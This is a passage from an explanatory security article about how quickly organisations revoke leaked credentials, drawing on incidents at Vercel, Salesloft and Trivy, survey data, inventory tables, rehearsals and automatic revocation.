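Short-lived credentials would more clearly have helped Vercel's customers. A static database password copied from Vercel kept working until the customer changed it, even after Vercel had removed the attacker. Customers whom Vercel identified only on 22 April may have lost three more days before changing theirs if they had not already acted on its general advice. An application that gets hourly tokens through workload identity would have had no such password to steal. But short lifetimes would not have protected data the attacker reached during the first hour. Limiting what the employee's account could open might have stopped the attack before it reached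 any customer.

### How long organisations take

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) has the most direct survey figures on response times. It found that 24% of organisations take more than 24 hours to rotate or revoke a credential after a possible exposure, and 30% take more than a day to triage a serious credential leak (decide how urgent it is and who should handle it). Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing machine credentials, commissioned the survey.

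The article doesn't give the number of respondents, so the sampling error is unclear. The figures are also self-reported, and they don't show how much longer than a day the slowest organisations took. They are reasonable evidence that slow revocation is common, but they aren't precise estimates.

An organisation that does well on this survey could still have been exposed for a long time, because the survey measures response time from when the organisation learns of a possible leak, which may be well after the theft. Salesloft would have been among the fast 76% in August 2025, although the thefts had begun 12 days before it revoked the tokens. Even revoking a key within 24 hours is slow when thieves try exposed keys within minutes.

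### What slows revocation

An organisation can't revoke a credential it doesn't know about. In the same survey, more than 16% of organisations said they don't track the creation of new AI-related identities, which include the accounts and tokens that agents use. The Cloud Security Alliance says AI projects often begin as temporary trials. A trial's credentials may keep working after it ends, or the trial may become essential to the business before anyone has recorded what it uses.

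Shared keys are harder to replace. At least 33 of Aqua Security's automated workflows used the aqua-bot token, so anyone replacing it had to consider all of them. If the retailer's support agent, stock system and accounts department all used one payment key, cancelling it would stop all three. The logs would also show the same key for every request, making it hard to tell the thief's refunds from the accounts department's.

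Fear of an outage is often justified. When the Trivy team apparently replaced the aqua-bot token, one scheduled job failed six times in a row. After the March attack, the Apache Software Foundation disabled outside build actions that it had previously allowed from verified creators, although only a few of its projects used Trivy's actions. ASF Infra's *Trivy Security Incident* warned that builds might fail as a result. An employee who isn't sure what will break, and who has no authority to cause an outage, will probably wait for a manager.

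#### An inventory that people can use in an emergency

A credential inventory should answer these questions before an incident. The retailer's entry for its help-desk key might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Support systems team, with a named deputy |
| Used by | The ticket server only |
| Stored in | The broker |
| Permission | Read tickets |
| How to cancel it | Help-desk administrator page, under API keys |
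| Who may cancel it | Anyone on the security rota, without further approval |
| What stops working | The support agent, while staff answer tickets by hand |

The inventory should not contain the keys themselves, and the retailer needs a copy that it can open when its main systems are offline.

Suppose a hostile component could have reached 60 credentials. If one person needs 20 minutes to find out who owns each credential and how to revoke it, then five more to revoke it, the whole job takes 25 hours. With a complete inventory that lists owners and revocation steps, it takes five. If most of the services accept revocation requests from a script, the work may take minutes.

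The inventory also has to cover connections that employees create themselves, such as the Vercel employee's sign-up with Context.ai. An administrator can usually list the outside applications connected to employees' work accounts, then remove those that nobody needs.

### Rehearsals

The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to practise revoking credentials, and warns that a discussion exercise ending with "and then we revoke it" doesn't count unless the team can do it.

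The retailer could rehearse on a quiet weekday morning. One person announces that the ticket server is malicious, and the others follow the seven steps on a copy of the support agent. They then cancel the real help-desk key and try to use it, because the service may keep accepting the key for a while after the cancellation page shows success. They also watch for unexpected failures, such as a forgotten sales report that stops working. Such a failure is only a nuisance in a rehearsal, but it might persuade someone to turn the stolen key back on during a real attack.

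The time from the announcement to the last successful use of the old key is worth recording because it measures how long a thief would keep access after detection. The time from that last use until the support agent is working again is also worth recording. It shows how much an emergency replacement would disrupt the business, which helps managers decide in advance who may order one.

### Automatic revocation

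When a key leaks in public, the company that issued it can act before the owner knows. A scanner searches new public files for strings in recognisable key formats and sends each match to the issuer. The issuer checks whether the key still works, then cancels it or warns the owner. GitHub runs a scheme like this for public repositories. Instead of cancelling an exposed key, AWS blocks some of the actions that thieves commonly attempt. This is less likely to break the customer's systems, but it leaves the key partly usable.

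Revoking a key at its issuer also disables the copies in other people's forks, which would still work if the key were only deleted from a file. But a scanner can find a key only if it searches the right place and recognises the key's format. The Drift attacker, for example, took tokens from a private cloud environment. The malicious Trivy code sometimes uploaded stolen credentials to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, but it encrypted them first, so a search for key formats would not have found them.

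An organisation can also automate its own response. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends approving automatic revocation in advance for strong signs of exposure, so that responders don't have to wait for a manager's approval at night. The main drawback is that a false alarm causes an outage.

Suppose that wrongly revoking the payment token costs the retailer £200 in delayed refunds and staff time, while leaving a stolen token active for another day costs £500, the daily refund limit. Automatic revocation is then worthwhile if more than about 29% of alarms are correct (200/700). Alarms about use of the token from an unfamiliar network address might well be correct that often. If only one in 20 of a scanner's warnings about components were correct, as in the earlier registry example, a person should check each warning before revoking anything.
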